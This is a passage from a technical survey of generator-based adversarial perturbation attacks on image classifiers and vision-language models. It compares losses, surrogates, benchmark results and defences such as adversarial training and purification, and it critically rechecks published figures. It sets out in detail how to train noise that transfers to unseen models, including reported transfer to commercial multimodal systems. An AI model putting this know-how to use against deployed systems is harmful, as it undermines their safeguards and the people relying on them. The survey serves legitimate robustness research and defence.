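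Some of the gap remained after three passes. Zhang and colleagues made noise against Inception-v4 and tested it on an adversarially trained Inception-v3. PAR-AdvGAN succeeded on 20.2% of images, while TI-FGSM, an iterated attack that smooths the gradient, succeeded on 39.7%. Zhang and colleagues call the difference slight and attribute it to TI-FGSM's continued use of the classifier's gradients. That can't be the whole explanation, because PGD also uses the gradients and succeeded on only 14.5%.

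## Fooling models and image types the generator never saw

A generator's weights stay fixed after training, so it cannot adjust to a victim that differs from its surrogate. It may also have learned noise that works only on the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's score for the correct class is $3u + 5v$ and the victim's is $3u + 5w$, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ measure how strongly three features appear in the image, and the budget lets the generator weaken one feature by 1. Weakening $u$ would lower both scores by 3, but a loss computed from the surrogate's scores favours weakening $v$, which lowers the surrogate's score by 5 and leaves the victim's unchanged.

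In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2021) trained a generator against VGG-16 with GAP's loss and an L-infinity budget of 10. It fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of photographs, but ResNet-152 on only 53.5%. ATNs and GAP's universal noise had shown similar drops. Later researchers tried to reduce the drop by making the generator attack something that many classifiers share, or by choosing a different surrogate.

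### Comparing scores before and after the attack

Cross-Domain Attack still uses the surrogate's class scores, but compares them with its scores for the clean image. If the surrogate gives the clean image the raw scores $a$ and the perturbed image the raw scores $a'$, training raises the loss

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}$$

where $y$ is the correct class, or the surrogate's own answer if the image has no label. Ordinary cross-entropy has the same form but uses $a'$ alone. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* calls the new version relativistic, after a similar loss for GANs.

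Suppose an image's clean scores for three classes are (10, 2, 1), with the correct class first, and its perturbed scores are (6, 5, 1). The surrogate still gives the correct class a probability of 0.73, so ordinary cross-entropy is only 0.32. The relativistic loss is 7.05, because the correct class's score has fallen by 4 and a wrong class's score has risen by 3. The gradient on the correct class's score has a size of 0.27 with cross-entropy and 0.999 with the relativistic loss, so the relativistic loss gives the generator a much stronger training signal on this image.

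The 2019 paper attributes the better transfer partly to these stronger gradients. GAP's outer logarithm also strengthens the gradient, to about 0.86 in this example, but its effect fades once an image fools the surrogate, while the relativistic gradient stays near 1.

The paper compares two generators trained on paintings against ResNet-152, one with the relativistic loss and one with plain cross-entropy. The relativistic loss raised the fooling ratio on four other classifiers by 7 to 9 points, for example from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121. Plain cross-entropy reached 66% to 79% on these classifiers, so most of the transfer did not depend on the new loss.

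### Attacking the middle of the network

Nakka and Salzmann dropped the class scores altogether. Their generator also outputs a whole image, which they clip to the budget, but the loss measures how far the noise moves the surrogate's internal responses at one layer $\ell$:

$$L_{feat} = \lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x') \rVert_F^2$$

Here $f_\ell(x)$ is the table of responses at that layer, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. If three responses change from (2, 0, 5) to (2, 6, 1), the loss is 0 + 36 + 16 = 52. Training raises this feature-separation loss without using labels, and the loss keeps increasing with larger changes even after the predicted class has flipped.

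The choice of layer matters because layers at different depths respond to different features. Nakka and Salzmann generated images that strongly activate individual filters in several networks. Early layers responded to colours and edges, late layers to objects, and middle layers to textures that looked similar across networks. Attacking early layers required more noise than the limit allowed. Attacking late layers worked on the surrogate but transferred poorly because their features depend too much on the particular network and its task.

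Nakka and Salzmann tried each block of layers in turn, about five per network. They settled on the first convolution of the fourth block in VGG-16, the third of four stages in ResNet-152, and similar depths in the other surrogates. The best layer for a surrogate was the same whichever victim model they attacked, so an attacker can choose it by testing on their own models. They do not claim these layers are optimal, and suggest that attacking several at once might work better.

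They compared the three losses on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 10. The table gives each generator's average fooling ratio on the four classifiers not used to train it.

| Surrogate | GAP's loss | Relativistic loss | Feature separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.5% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 62.6% | 66.3% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 94.9% |
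| Inception-v3 | 88.0% | 91.4% | 94.1% |

Feature separation did best with every surrogate, beating the relativistic loss by 10.3 points on average. On the surrogates themselves, all three losses scored between 96.5% and 99.9%, so success there barely predicts how well the noise will transfer.

The surrogate mattered more than the loss. GAP's older loss with Inception-v3 as the surrogate reached 88.0%, well above the newer feature separation loss with VGG-16.

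The noise also transferred from classification to object detection. With a noise budget of 16, Nakka and Salzmann used generators trained against ImageNet classifiers to attack SSD, which finds and labels objects in a photograph. They scored it by mean average precision, which is 100 when the program finds every object, labels it correctly and reports nothing else. Four versions of SSD averaged 62.7 on clean images. Feature separation lowered this average to 9.3, the relativistic loss to 14.4 and GAP's loss to 14.5.

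### Paintings, comics and X-rays

An attacker may have a copy of an ImageNet classifier but no photographs like the ones it will classify. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* therefore trains generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics images or 10,000 chest X-rays to fool ImageNet classifiers. In one test, noise made against VGG-16 with a size limit of 10 fooled ResNet-152 on 58.2% of photographs when the generator was trained on comics, 52.6% when it was trained on photographs and 47.9% when it was trained on paintings.

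Nakka and Salzmann repeated the experiment with all three losses. The next table averages over the same five surrogates, again leaving out attacks on the surrogate itself. (The averages they print for comics, paintings and X-rays include those attacks, which makes them look better than the average for photographs.)

| Training images | GAP's loss | Relativistic loss | Feature separation |
|---|---|---|---|
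| Photographs | 73.5% | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Comics | 71.3% | 75.8% | 88.6% |
| Paintings | 66.5% | 71.3% | 85.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 37.8% | 37.2% | 56.7% |

Training on comics worked about as well as training on photographs with every loss, while training on paintings lowered results by 2 to 7 points. GAP's loss was not designed for this purpose, but its results fell only a few points more than those of the other losses. The ability to train on other kinds of picture therefore seems to come mainly from attacking an ImageNet classifier with a generator, and only slightly from the relativistic loss. X-rays worked much worse. Nakka and Salzmann found that the features of X-rays in a classifier's middle layers were further from those of photographs than the features of paintings and comics were.

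In a harder test that also removes the ImageNet surrogate, the 2019 paper trains generators against ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and uses their noise on ImageNet classifiers. With a budget of 10, the best of these generators fooled ResNet-50 on 33.7% of photographs, compared with 18.1% for random noise of the same size. The paper's conclusion gives much higher success rates, about 88% and 72%, but with a budget of 32. At that size, random noise alone fooled VGG-19 on 61.1% of photographs and ResNet-50 on 47.2%.

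Nakka and Salzmann ran a version of this test with a budget of 10 and five victim models. Feature separation averaged 68.5%, GAP's loss 59.0% and the relativistic loss 50.0%. The relativistic loss was the weakest of the three in the setting furthest from the training data, although it was designed to transfer between kinds of image.

### Aiming at a chosen class on an unfamiliar model

Targeted noise transfers less easily than untargeted noise because it must cause one particular wrong classification. Naseer and colleagues argued in 2021 that noise trained with losses based on class boundaries transfers badly because the boundaries differ between models. Their method, TTP, trains a generator so that the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images match its outputs for real photographs of the target class.

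Let $P'$ be the probabilities that the surrogate gives a perturbed image and $Q$ the probabilities that it gives a photograph of the target class. The main part of the loss is

$$L = D_{KL}(P' \,\Vert\, Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P'), \qquad D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

The loss is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical, and about 2.0 when $P'$ is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and $Q$ is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). It depends on every probability in the list, whereas a targeted cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the target class. So if photographs of fire engines usually get a small probability of "ambulance", the noise should produce that too.

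TTP adds the same loss for rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the training images. A third term measures how similar the surrogate's output for each perturbed image is to its outputs for the perturbed copies in the batch, and does the same among the target photographs. Training makes the two patterns of similarity alike. Naseer and colleagues used 50,000 training images and 1,300 photographs of each target class, and trained a separate generator for each class.

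The table shows the share of ImageNet validation images that the victim model assigned to the attacker's target class, averaged over ten target classes, with a perturbation budget of 16.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to VGG-19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Po-TRIP (no generator) | 12.0% | 19.4% | 3.2% |
| GAP | 58.5% | 71.7% | 15.8% |
| Cross-Domain Attack | 64.6% | 73.6% | 16.2% |
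| TTP | 78.2% | 81.6% | 45.9% |
| TTP, four surrogates of one family | 90.4% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

The other generators were far ahead of Po-TRIP, the strongest attack without a generator in this test. TTP's lead over the other generators was much larger when the surrogate was VGG-19, from which noise transfers badly. Training against four networks of the same family raised the rate by another 12 to 26 points. With 100 target classes instead of ten, TTP's rate from ResNet-50 to VGG-19 fell from 78.2% to 69.6%, so the ten classes were somewhat easier than average.

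TTP does not need a surrogate trained with class labels. Naseer and colleagues also trained generators against MoCo, a network that learned from unlabelled images, and report that these generators transferred better than GAP and Cross-Domain Attack generators trained against a classifier that had learned from labels.

### Surrogates that learned without labels

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, took both ideas further by attacking the internal features of two networks trained without labels. Both are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and mix information between them using attention. For each patch, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one patch's query with the other patches' keys to determine how much of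 each value to mix into that patch.

One of the two networks, DINO, learned to give similar outputs for different views of the same image. The other, MAE, learned to fill in hidden patches. Wu and colleagues expected DINO's features to describe shapes and MAE's to describe textures, so that noise which disrupted both would fool more victims. Their method, dSVA, trains the generator to lower

$$L = \lambda \cos\big(F_1(x) \odot \gamma S_1,\; F_1(x') \odot \gamma S_1\big) + (1-\lambda)\cos\big(F_2(x) \odot \gamma S_2,\; F_2(x') \odot \gamma S_2\big)$$

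$F_1$ contains DINO's keys and $F_2$ contains MAE's queries, both from the second-to-last layer. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so lowering it turns the features away from their clean values. $S$ is a map of the patches the network attends to most, $\odot$ multiplies each patch's features by its entry in the map, and λ is 0.5.

Wu and colleagues set γ to 100, but it has no effect in this formula, because multiplying either list by a positive number does not change the cosine. The attention map would also cancel if the cosine were computed separately for each patch, so it matters only if one cosine covers all the patches.

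The joint generator averaged 79.5% across twelve classifiers with a noise budget of 10, compared with 65.1% for DINO alone and 66.4% for MAE alone. This supports the idea that the two kinds of feature complement each other.

The comparison with Cross-Domain Attack is less favourable to dSVA. When Wu and colleagues trained a Cross-Domain Attack generator against an ordinary vision transformer with labels, it averaged 75.6%. On the five transformers among the victims, both methods averaged 63.6%. Cross-Domain Attack had averaged 41.0% on those five with DenseNet-169 as its surrogate, so most of the improvement on transformers came from using a transformer as the surrogate. dSVA's advantage was on the convolutional networks, where it averaged 91.7% and Cross-Domain Attack averaged 84.7%. Wu and colleagues did not include feature separation in this comparison.

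### The 2026 benchmark

In their February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested many of these attacks under the same settings, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs resized to 224 by 224 pixels and an L-infinity budget of 16. The eight ordinary victim models were four convolutional networks and four transformers. An attack succeeded if the model misclassified the image. Figures in the next two tables are percentages.

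| Victim | Feature separation | Cross-Domain Attack | dSVA | GE-AdvGAN | DiffAttack | ADA | FAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.6 | 97.1 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 92.3 | 71.7 | 87.0 |
| VGG-16 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 51.3 | 89.4 | 68.4 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 51.3 | 80.6 | 63.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 75.9 | 46.4 |
| ViT | 53.5 | 38.3 | 56.3 | 18.1 | 30.7 | 18.1 | 16.0 |
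| PiT | 69.7 | 44.6 | 36.5 | 12.1 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 26.6 |
| Visformer | 98.4 | 91.6 | 66.1 | 37.8 | 44.5 | 50.9 | 32.4 |
| Swin | 94.1 | 68.7 | 53.1 | 27.0 | 47.1 | 39.5 | 32.6 |

The other five victims had defences. One was trained on adversarial examples, three (HGD, NRP and DiffPure) try to remove the noise from the image, and one uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image. The last row is the average over all 13 victims.

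| Victim | Feature separation | Cross-Domain Attack | dSVA | GE-AdvGAN | DiffAttack | ADA | FAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 41.1 | 42.1 | 42.5 | 41.2 | 45.7 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| HGD | 97.3 | 94.8 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 1.4 | 25.4 |
| Randomised smoothing | 29.4 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 36.0 | 39.7 | 27.9 | 28.6 |
| NRP | 69.8 | 70.8 | 15.3 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 32.2 | 66.9 |
| DiffPure | 26.0 | 32.5 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 34.3 | 26.3 | 21.4 |
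| Average of 13 | 75.07 | 69.64 | 58.52 | 52.24 | 48.19 | 44.05 | 42.85 |

Feature separation and Cross-Domain Attack each fooled all four convolutional networks on more than 95% of images, but fooled ViT, the plain vision transformer, on only 53.5% and 38.3%. Both did far better on Visformer, a transformer that also uses convolutions. The best generator on ViT was dSVA, with 56.3%, but it did worse than both on the other three transformers.

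GE-AdvGAN trains an AdvGAN-style generator with edited gradients, computed from copies of the image with altered frequencies. It worked well on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 but fooled PiT on only 12.1% of images. DiffAttack made the least noticeable changes in Shaar and colleagues' test with human viewers. In this benchmark its fooling rate averaged 48.19%, with 92.3% on ResNet-50 and no more than 59.2% on any other victim model. The benchmark's common settings limit noise to 16, but DiffAttack normally has no such limit, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether they clipped its images.

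### Whether the generators shared a surrogate

Wang and colleagues write that they made the noise against ResNet-50 "unless specified". They repeat this in the captions for most other attacks, but not in the caption for generators. The scores suggest that some of the generators used a different surrogate.

Noise usually works best on the surrogate model used to create it. GE-AdvGAN, ADA and dSVA scored 18 to 22 points higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which suggests that their surrogate was not ResNet-50. This evidence is not conclusive, because DeCoWA, a per-image attack that did use ResNet-50, also scored 6 points higher on VGG-16. But attacks known to have used another surrogate show the same gap of about 22 points. TGR, for example, computes its noise on ViT, and it fooled VGG-16 on 80.3% of images and ResNet-50 on 57.9%.

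dSVA uses DINO and MAE as surrogates by design. DiffAttack and FAP show the opposite pattern, scoring highest on ResNet-50, so they probably used it as a surrogate. Feature separation and Cross-Domain Attack scored so close to 100% on both networks that their surrogates can't be inferred from the results. Neither method's original paper lists ResNet-50 among its surrogates, though Wang and colleagues could have trained new generators.

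The ranking of generators is therefore less informative than it looks. Feature separation leads Cross-Domain Attack by 5.4 points, but in Nakka and Salzmann's tests, changing only the surrogate moved feature separation's average by 23 points.

### Errors that the noise did not cause

The adversarially trained classifier misclassified 38% to 46% of images under every generator. It would have made some of these errors without noise, but Wang and colleagues do not report its error rate on clean images.

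The benchmark's other results suggest that the adversarially trained model misclassifies close to 40% of clean images. Iterated FGSM transfers badly, fooling ViT on only 7.5% of images, yet it was counted as succeeding on 39.7% against that model. The lowest figure against it for any untargeted attack was ADA's 38.4%. If the model already gets about 38.4% of clean images wrong, feature separation added fewer than 3 points and fooled it on only about 4% of the images it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

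Nakka and Salzmann did measure clean errors on a different adversarially trained network. It misclassified 53.7% of clean photographs, and generators trained against SqueezeNet with a budget of 16 raised that error rate by only 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points. Nakka and Salzmann considered a model with so many clean errors unsuitable for practical use.

Randomised smoothing has the same problem, with iterated FGSM at 26.2% and feature separation at 29.4%. Some attacks did succeed against HGD, however. HGD's clean error rate must be low, since its error rate under ADA's noise was 1.4%, and feature separation raised its error rate to 97.3%.

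### Generators compared with attacks that start afresh

In 2019, generators had a clear lead over per-image attacks. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* compares a generator trained on paintings with TI-DIM, an iterated attack that randomly resizes the image and smooths the gradient. Both used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16. On three other ordinary classifiers, the generator's success rate averaged 99.5% and TI-DIM's averaged 67.9%. On three adversarially trained classifiers, the generator averaged 81.7% after its output was smoothed, and TI-DIM averaged 43.8%. The paper calls these "absolute" gains of 46.6% and 86.5%, but those figures are relative, and the leads were about 32 and 38 percentage points.

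By 2026, the best per-image attacks outperformed the generators. The table groups Wang and colleagues' results by type of victim model and includes the three attacks with the highest overall averages, none of which uses a generator.

| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defended models | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 99.0% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| DRA | 96.0% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 86.4% |
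| MEF | 95.0% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 77.5% |
| Feature separation | 99.2% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| Cross-Domain Attack | 97.7% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |

OPS computes its gradients through many randomly altered versions of the surrogate and the image. DRA first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely. MEF looks for noise in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the image do not undo the attack. Feature separation matched OPS on convolutional networks, and nearly all of the gap between them came from transformers and defended models. On ViT, OPS reached 90.6%, 37 points more than feature separation.

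Wang and colleagues warn that comparing different categories of attack can mislead, since an attacker can combine them. For example, DRA's retrained surrogate could presumably also be used to train a generator. The paper also notes that many recent attacks transfer better because they average gradients over many copies of an image, which takes more computation. It gives no timings, so the benchmark does not show how much speed an attacker would lose by choosing OPS over feature separation to gain 16 points.

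Generators did relatively better in targeted attacks. M3D, which trains a generator against two surrogates and limits how much their predictions differ, averaged 46.8% over the 13 victim models. Only L2T, a per-image attack that learns which image transformations to combine, did better, with 56.6%. TTP averaged 29.9%.

TTP's rate on ResNet-50 was 71.1%, although Naseer and colleagues had reported 97.0% when ResNet-50 was also the surrogate. The gap again suggests a different surrogate or a different version of the network. Neither M3D nor TTP made the adversarially trained model choose the target class on more than 0.2% of images. The model's errors on clean images hardly affect this figure, because the model rarely chooses the target class by mistake.

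### Models that connect images and text

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures or match pictures with captions, so an attacker may want to imitate any scene, not just one of a thousand classes. Training a separate generator for each target is then impractical. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a single generator that takes the target picture as input and outputs noise that can be added to any unrelated photograph. They trained it without labels on LAION-400M, a collection of web images, and then adapted it to particular tasks. The surrogate was the image encoder of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a common form.

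In a test on MSCOCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, the victim model ranked captions by how well they fit the altered photograph. The table shows how often a caption of the attacker's chosen picture ranked first or in the top ten, for two larger versions of CLIP.

| Attack | ViT-B/16, first | ViT-B/16, top ten | ViT-L/14, first | ViT-L/14, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival attack | 6.8% | 27.8% | 5.4% | 20.6% |
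| AnyAttack, CLIP surrogate only | 12.2% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 23.6% |
| AnyAttack, additional surrogates | 14.8% | 48.0% | 12.0% | 47.4% |

AnyAttack got most of its lead from the additional surrogates used in the final stage of training. With CLIP as the only surrogate, it was only slightly ahead of the best rival on the top-ten measure, and on ViT-L/14 it ranked the chosen caption first less often than the rival did. Additional surrogates also gave it the lead on SNLI-VE, a test of whether a sentence follows from a picture. Its success rate there was 17.5% with one surrogate, below the best rival's 24.8%, and 44.8% with several. Even the strongest version ranked the chosen caption first for fewer than one image in six.

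Zhang and colleagues also report that the noise transferred to commercial systems from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies have since replaced those models, so this is not evidence that the attack works on current ones.

*VisInject* (2026) reuses AnyAttack's published weights without retraining, with a budget of 16. It notes that AnyAttack can make a photograph resemble a chosen picture to the model, but has no built-in way to make the model output a chosen phrase.

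## Defences against perturbation generators

A defender needs a threat model, which specifies the changes to an image that a classifier should withstand, what the attacker wants, and how much the attacker knows. A norm and a budget define the permitted changes exactly, so the defender can train the classifier on them, measure its accuracy under them, or try to prove that none of them changes its prediction.

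### What a budget makes possible

No classifier can withstand changes of every size. With an L-infinity budget of 128, an attacker can turn any photograph into the same plain grey picture, since no pixel value is more than 128 levels away from 128. A classifier whose answer never changed within that budget would have to give every photograph the same label as the grey picture.

Similar images from different classes can greatly reduce the perturbation size that a defence can withstand. The 7 and the 9 that Goodfellow found in MNIST are only 3.21 apart in L2 distance on the 0 to 1 scale, so the image halfway between them is about 1.6 from each. No classifier can label both digits correctly and keep those labels under all L2 changes of up to 1.61. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 avoids this conflict, because the halfway image differs from each digit by at least 0.498 at some pixel.

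Testing with an attack can only show that a classifier is weak. If PGD fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images, the classifier's worst-case accuracy on those images is at most 60%, and a stronger attack might show that it is lower. A proof can guarantee that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. Suppose a linear classifier with pixel weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 gives the correct class a lead of 40 points. An L-infinity budget of 10 lets an attacker cut the lead by at most 10 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 35, so no generator can change the answer, however well it is trained. If the lead were 30, an attack could succeed. The worst case is much harder to compute for a deep network. Randomised smoothing avoids that computation and gives a statistical guarantee, usually for L2 changes.

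Tests and proofs of robustness within a size budget do not cover changes outside it. On the warm-up leaderboard for unrestricted adversarial examples, a contest in telling birds from bicycles, a ResNet without any defence kept 92.2% accuracy when the attacker tried a grid of small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy fell to 1.6% under SPSA, which searches for small pixel changes using only the model's scores. Both figures exclude the fifth of the images on which the model was least confident. Two adversarially trained entries scored at least 95% on every test, so one model can resist several kinds of change on a task with only two classes.

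### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training loop. At each step, the defender runs an attack on the current classifier to find noise for a batch of images, then adjusts the classifier's weights $w$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images, using their correct labels. The next batch faces a fresh attack on the updated classifier. The aim, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, is

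$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

With seven steps of PGD as the attack, each weight update takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN against three kinds of adversarial training. The first used FGSM noise, the second added FGSM noise made against other networks, and the third used iterated noise. They assumed the attacker did not know about the defence, so they trained the generator against an ordinary classifier and then tried its noise on a defended one. They acknowledge that this setting is weaker than usual. The table gives the success rates against iterated adversarial training, where "Optimisation" is a slow per-image attack.

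| Classifier | FGSM | Optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

Across all three defences, AdvGAN had the highest success rate in 14 of 15 comparisons, with model B in this table as the exception. Its rates were above 94% without a defence and no higher than 30% with one. If these rates count every wrong answer, they include images the classifier would misclassify without any added noise. A similar Wide ResNet trained on PGD noise misclassifies about 12.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so FGSM and the optimisation attack may have added only one or two percentage points to the error rate, and AdvGAN about eight. The optimisation attack is also designed to keep its noise small, which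 puts it at a disadvantage when the noise has to work on a different classifier.

AdvGAN's best-known result came from a public challenge that Mądry's group ran on an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, with a noise limit of 0.3. AdvGAN took first place among the black-box attacks by lowering the classifier's accuracy to 92.76%. When Xiao and colleagues could train the generator directly against the defended classifier, accuracy fell to 88.93%, compared with 91.69% for the optimisation attack and 93.66% for PGD.

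According to the project's page, *mnist challenge*, black-box entries closed on 15 October 2017, and the group released the secret model four days later. AdvGAN's first place among black-box attacks therefore does not show how it compares with attacks developed after 2017. The challenge's white-box leaderboard stopped taking entries in May 2022.

An attacker who knows about adversarial training can train a new generator against the defended classifier. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* reports this test on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8 and a classifier trained on PGD noise. AdvGAN lowered accuracy from 87.25% to 84.98%, whereas PGD with 100 steps lowered it to 45.29%. AdvGAN therefore failed to produce harmful noise for most of the images that PGD fooled within the same budget. A defender who tested only with AdvGAN would have overestimated the classifier's worst-case accuracy by about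 40 points.

### A generator as the training partner

The defender can also replace PGD in the training loop with a generator. The two networks then train in turn, the generator to raise the loss and the classifier to lower it. This removes PGD's repeated gradient steps, but the classifier trains only on the noise the generator has learned to make.

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, proposed an early version. Their generator does not take the photograph as input. It takes Δ, the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to the pixels, and so needs a backward pass through the classifier for every image. It minimises

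$$F(x+G(\Delta))_y + c_g \lVert G(\Delta)\rVert_2^2$$

where $F(\cdot)_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $c_g$ weights a soft penalty on size. After each generator update, the classifier takes one step on a loss that gives clean and perturbed images equal weight.

Since a probability can fall by at most 1, a perturbation whose penalty exceeds 1 is always worse for the generator than no perturbation. An ideal generator would therefore keep the L2 norm below $1/\sqrt{c_g}$, or 10 if $c_g$ is 0.01. A real generator can exceed that limit, so the set of perturbations the classifier trains on is not precisely defined. Lee and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, because the fast gradient method adds the same amount of noise to every image, regardless of how much is needed to fool the classifier.

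Lee and colleagues' classifier also became more accurate on clean images. Over 50 training runs, average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100. They deliberately used a small network, which had more room for improvement. The evidence for robustness is weak, since they tested only fast-gradient attacks, which take a single step. Training took three to four times as long as adversarial training with the fast gradient method.

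### What the convergence theorem assumes

Haldar and Song analyse the same contest mathematically, with a hard bound on the noise. They had shown that a large enough network can approximate their ideal attack, and another theorem concerns how good the classifier becomes with more data. If $n$ is the number of training examples, the trained classifier's worst-case loss exceeds the best possible one by an amount that shrinks faster than

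$$n^{-2/(2+r)}$$

where $r$ is any number above the ratio of the data's intrinsic dimension to the smoothness of the functions involved. (There is one such ratio for the attack and another for the classifier, and the larger one counts.) If the ratio is 2, halving the excess takes roughly four times as much data. If it is 20, it takes about 2,000 times as much.

The theorem requires the best classifier to be a smooth function and the best attack to be smooth except at borders between regions. A small change in either network must cause at most a proportionally small change in the loss. Training must also come very close to the best network available, and the attack must be nearly optimal against every classifier considered, including those that training later discards.

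Another condition, which is harder to accept, requires that the loss an attacker gives up by using slightly worse noise be at most a constant times the square of the difference between that noise and the best noise. This fails when the best noise lies at the size limit, as it does in Haldar and Song's own example of logistic regression. Suppose the loss falls by 0.1 for every level by which the noise falls short of the limit. A shortfall of 1 level lowers the loss by 0.1, which is 0.1 times the square of the shortfall. A shortfall of 0.01 lowers it by 0.001, which is 10 times the square. This multiple grows without bound as the shortfall shrinks, so no constant is large enough, and the theorem as stated does not cover this ordinary case.

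The theorem also does not show that alternately training the networks will converge. Haldar and Song rely on a classical result that zero-sum games have an equilibrium, but that result needs extra assumptions, such as letting players randomise. Suppose a classifier can resist noise A or noise B but not both. When it resists A, the generator switches to B, the classifier adapts, and the generator switches back, so neither ever reaches a stable choice.

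Their experiments went better than this example suggests, although the problems were very small. On four two-dimensional datasets, the generator-trained classifier's test loss under attack approached that of a classifier trained on PGD noise. The generator-trained classifier made fewer errors on two of the datasets and slightly more on a third. On the fourth, it made fewer errors against FGSM and slightly more against PGD. At larger budgets, training on perturbed data alone distorted the boundary between classes. Haldar and Song fixed this by including clean data in the loss, as Lee and colleagues had done.

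### Generators compared with PGD in training

*Robustness-via-Synthesis* trains an image classifier with a generator that turns random numbers into noise without seeing the photograph. The loss uses the optimal transport distance to measure how far the noise shifts the classifier's internal features across a whole batch. This is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by matching the clean features to the perturbed ones. For example, if two images have feature values of 0 and 10 and noise changes them to 9 and 1, the closest matching pairs 0 with 1 and 10 with 9. The average squared distance is then 1, although each image moved by 9. The distance can therefore miss a large shift, but the classifier also trains on the correct labels of the perturbed images, which penalises such a swap.

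The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. CW is an iterated attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is based on the gap between the classifier's scores.

| Test | Trained on PGD noise | Trained with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.25% | 94.17% |
| FGSM | 62.64% | 79.99% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 49.67% | 69.02% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.91% | 57.50% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 45.29% | 48.62% |
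| CW, 20 steps | 46.99% | 41.21% |
| CW, 100 steps | 46.54% | 27.54% |
| AdvGAN | 84.98% | 72.44% |

The generator-trained classifier was clearly better on clean images and against weak attacks, but its lead shrank as the attacks took more steps. Its accuracy fell by 8.9 points when PGD went from 20 steps to 100, while the PGD-trained classifier lost only 0.6. This drop suggests that an even longer attack would lower its accuracy further. Under the longest CW attack, it was 19 points behind the PGD-trained classifier. It was also worse against AdvGAN, even though it had been trained against a generator.

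The generator did better than PGD training on the other two datasets. Under a 100-step CW attack, accuracy was 38.25% on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.87% for PGD training, and 46.33% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, compared with 41.60%. The paper's claim to beat standard adversarial training therefore holds for these attacks on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but not on CIFAR-10.

One result also casts doubt on how well AdvGAN tested the new defence. On CIFAR-100, the defended classifier kept 54.52% accuracy against a generator trained to attack it, but only 52.19% against noise made for an undefended classifier. An attacker with access to the defended model should do at least as well as one without it, so training directly against that model had not found the strongest generator.

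*Robustness-via-Synthesis* also lists mixed results that other groups published for their own generator-based methods on CIFAR-10. L2L, by Jiang and colleagues, kept 52.12% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps, about 7 points more than PGD training. In one version, its attacker network receives the classifier's gradient. Under PGD with 10 steps, L2L-DA, which adds a loss for diversity, kept 39.69% and Wang and Yu's GAN-based method kept 44.28%, both below PGD training's 47.33%. The evidence does not show that training against a generator is generally better than PGD training, and the test settings may have differed.

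### Cleaning the image first

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the noise before the image reaches it. *APE-GAN* (2017) trains a generator to turn adversarial examples back into the originals. *Defense-GAN* (2018), by Samangouei and colleagues, needs no adversarial examples. It trains a GAN on clean images and then, for each incoming image $x$, searches for the input $z$ that minimises

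$$\lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2^2$$

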